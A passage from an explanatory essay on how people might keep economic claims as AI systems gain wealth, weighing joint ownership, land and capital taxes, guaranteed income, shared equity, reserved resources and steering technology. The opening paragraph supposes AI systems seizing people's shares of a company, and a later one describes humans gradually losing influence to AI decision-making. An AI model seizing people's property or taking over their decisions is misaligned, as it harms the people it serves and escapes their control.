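People's property would be harder to separate from AI systems' property if they owned things together. Suppose an AI system owned a tenth of a company and people owned the rest. Seizing the people's shares might frighten the company's investors and suppliers, including other AI systems. This would protect people as long as their share was large enough that seizing it would cause harmful disruption.

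People could lose their property even if everyone obeyed the law. Suppose a house stands on land that a data centre would rent for $10,000 a year, and a new law taxes all land at 90% of its rental value. A family with $8,000 a year to spare can't pay the $9,000 tax and has to sell. The tax applies equally to people and AI systems, but it pushes out whoever makes less money from the land. Many places already reduce property taxes for elderly homeowners so that they don't have to sell. People could ask for the same exception, but they would need enough political influence to get it.

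### Ways to keep people's claims

#### A guaranteed income

In the 100-household economy, giving every household $40,000 a year would cost $4 million a year. That is 40% of all income if output hasn't grown, but only 4% if it has grown tenfold. The cost would then be small, as Korinek expects, but getting the owners to pay it could still be hard.

Trammell and Patel favour a high, progressive tax on capital. It would have to be global, because investors can avoid a national tax by putting new money elsewhere. If capital earns 5% a year, it takes about a decade for twice as much of it to end up in the country with lower taxes, but if it earns 100% a year, this takes at most a year. Today large countries can punish tax havens, as the United States did when it forced Switzerland to give up much of its banking secrecy. But a haven that attracted enough robot factories might outgrow the countries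 trying to punish it.

Albrecht thinks workers would bear much of the tax even if every country joined. Suppose savers insist on earning 5% after tax. With a 20% tax on returns, they invest only in projects that earn at least 6.25% before tax. Companies then build fewer machines, and the workers who would have used them earn less. This is a serious problem while most people still live on wages. Once few people do, the main drawback is slower growth, which Trammell and Patel accept in order to limit inequality.

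A consumption tax would discourage saving less, but an owner who reinvests everything would pay nothing until she spends. She could keep accumulating wealth and the power that comes with it.

Taxing land and other natural resources avoids some of these problems, since nobody can move land abroad or make less of it. Trammell and Patel reject this as a way to limit inequality because it can raise only about 5% of all income. It would work better for preventing poverty. In the 100-household economy, 5% of income would give each household $50,000 a year if output had grown tenfold, but only $5,000 if output hadn't grown. If AI made land scarcer, rents would rise and the tax would raise more.

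#### Shares instead of payments

A government could also give people part of the capital. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* mentions basic income, sovereign wealth models and equity-sharing as possible responses to unprecedented unemployment, but says the company is less certain about the right answers in that case. Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances and topping up small ones, perhaps with a "baby bonus" for every child. Mowshowitz doubts that inheritance taxes would raise much if medicine kept the rich alive indefinitely.

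Shares give people a vote in the company as well as an income, and a government can't cancel them as quietly as it can cut a benefit. But some people would sell them, and their children would then own nothing. A rule against selling would prevent this, but it would also stop people from selling shares when they need the money. If the state held the shares in a single fund, nobody could sell their part, but whoever controlled the state would also control the fund.

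None of these arrangements fully avoids the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because all of them depend on a government keeping its promises. Spreading the shares across many accounts, companies and countries would at least prevent any single government from taking everything.

#### Resources reserved for people

A guaranteed income may not be enough if machines push up the price of food, housing and energy. Noah Smith has proposed limiting the land and energy that data centres may use, which would tackle this directly. A government could go further and give each person a right to a certain amount of electricity, farmland and living space that nobody else could buy.

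This would cost AI companies little as long as people's share was small. It would also protect people from being outbid, which a cash payment can't do unless it rises with prices. But companies would want the reserved resources more as land and energy ran short, and the Ojibwe treaty shows how long powerful neighbours can obstruct a legal right. So besides the right itself, people would need independent courts and some physical control over the land and power stations.

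#### Steering the technology

*We Must Act Now* calls on leaders to steer AI toward helping people rather than replacing them. Governments could do this by funding research or by reducing the tax advantage machines have over labor. Trammell and Patel accept that policy can influence which machines companies build, but think it is hopeless as a permanent solution. If wages keep rising with the economy, a machine that replaces workers will eventually be profitable at almost any price.

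Their argument is convincing over the very long run if such machines are possible. It applies less to the next twenty years, and a delay could help a lot because people can bargain for shares, land and legal protection far more easily while companies and governments still need their work. Kulveit and colleagues would also use the time to measure how much influence people are losing, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP and the share of major company decisions that AI systems make. They stress that nobody yet has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.
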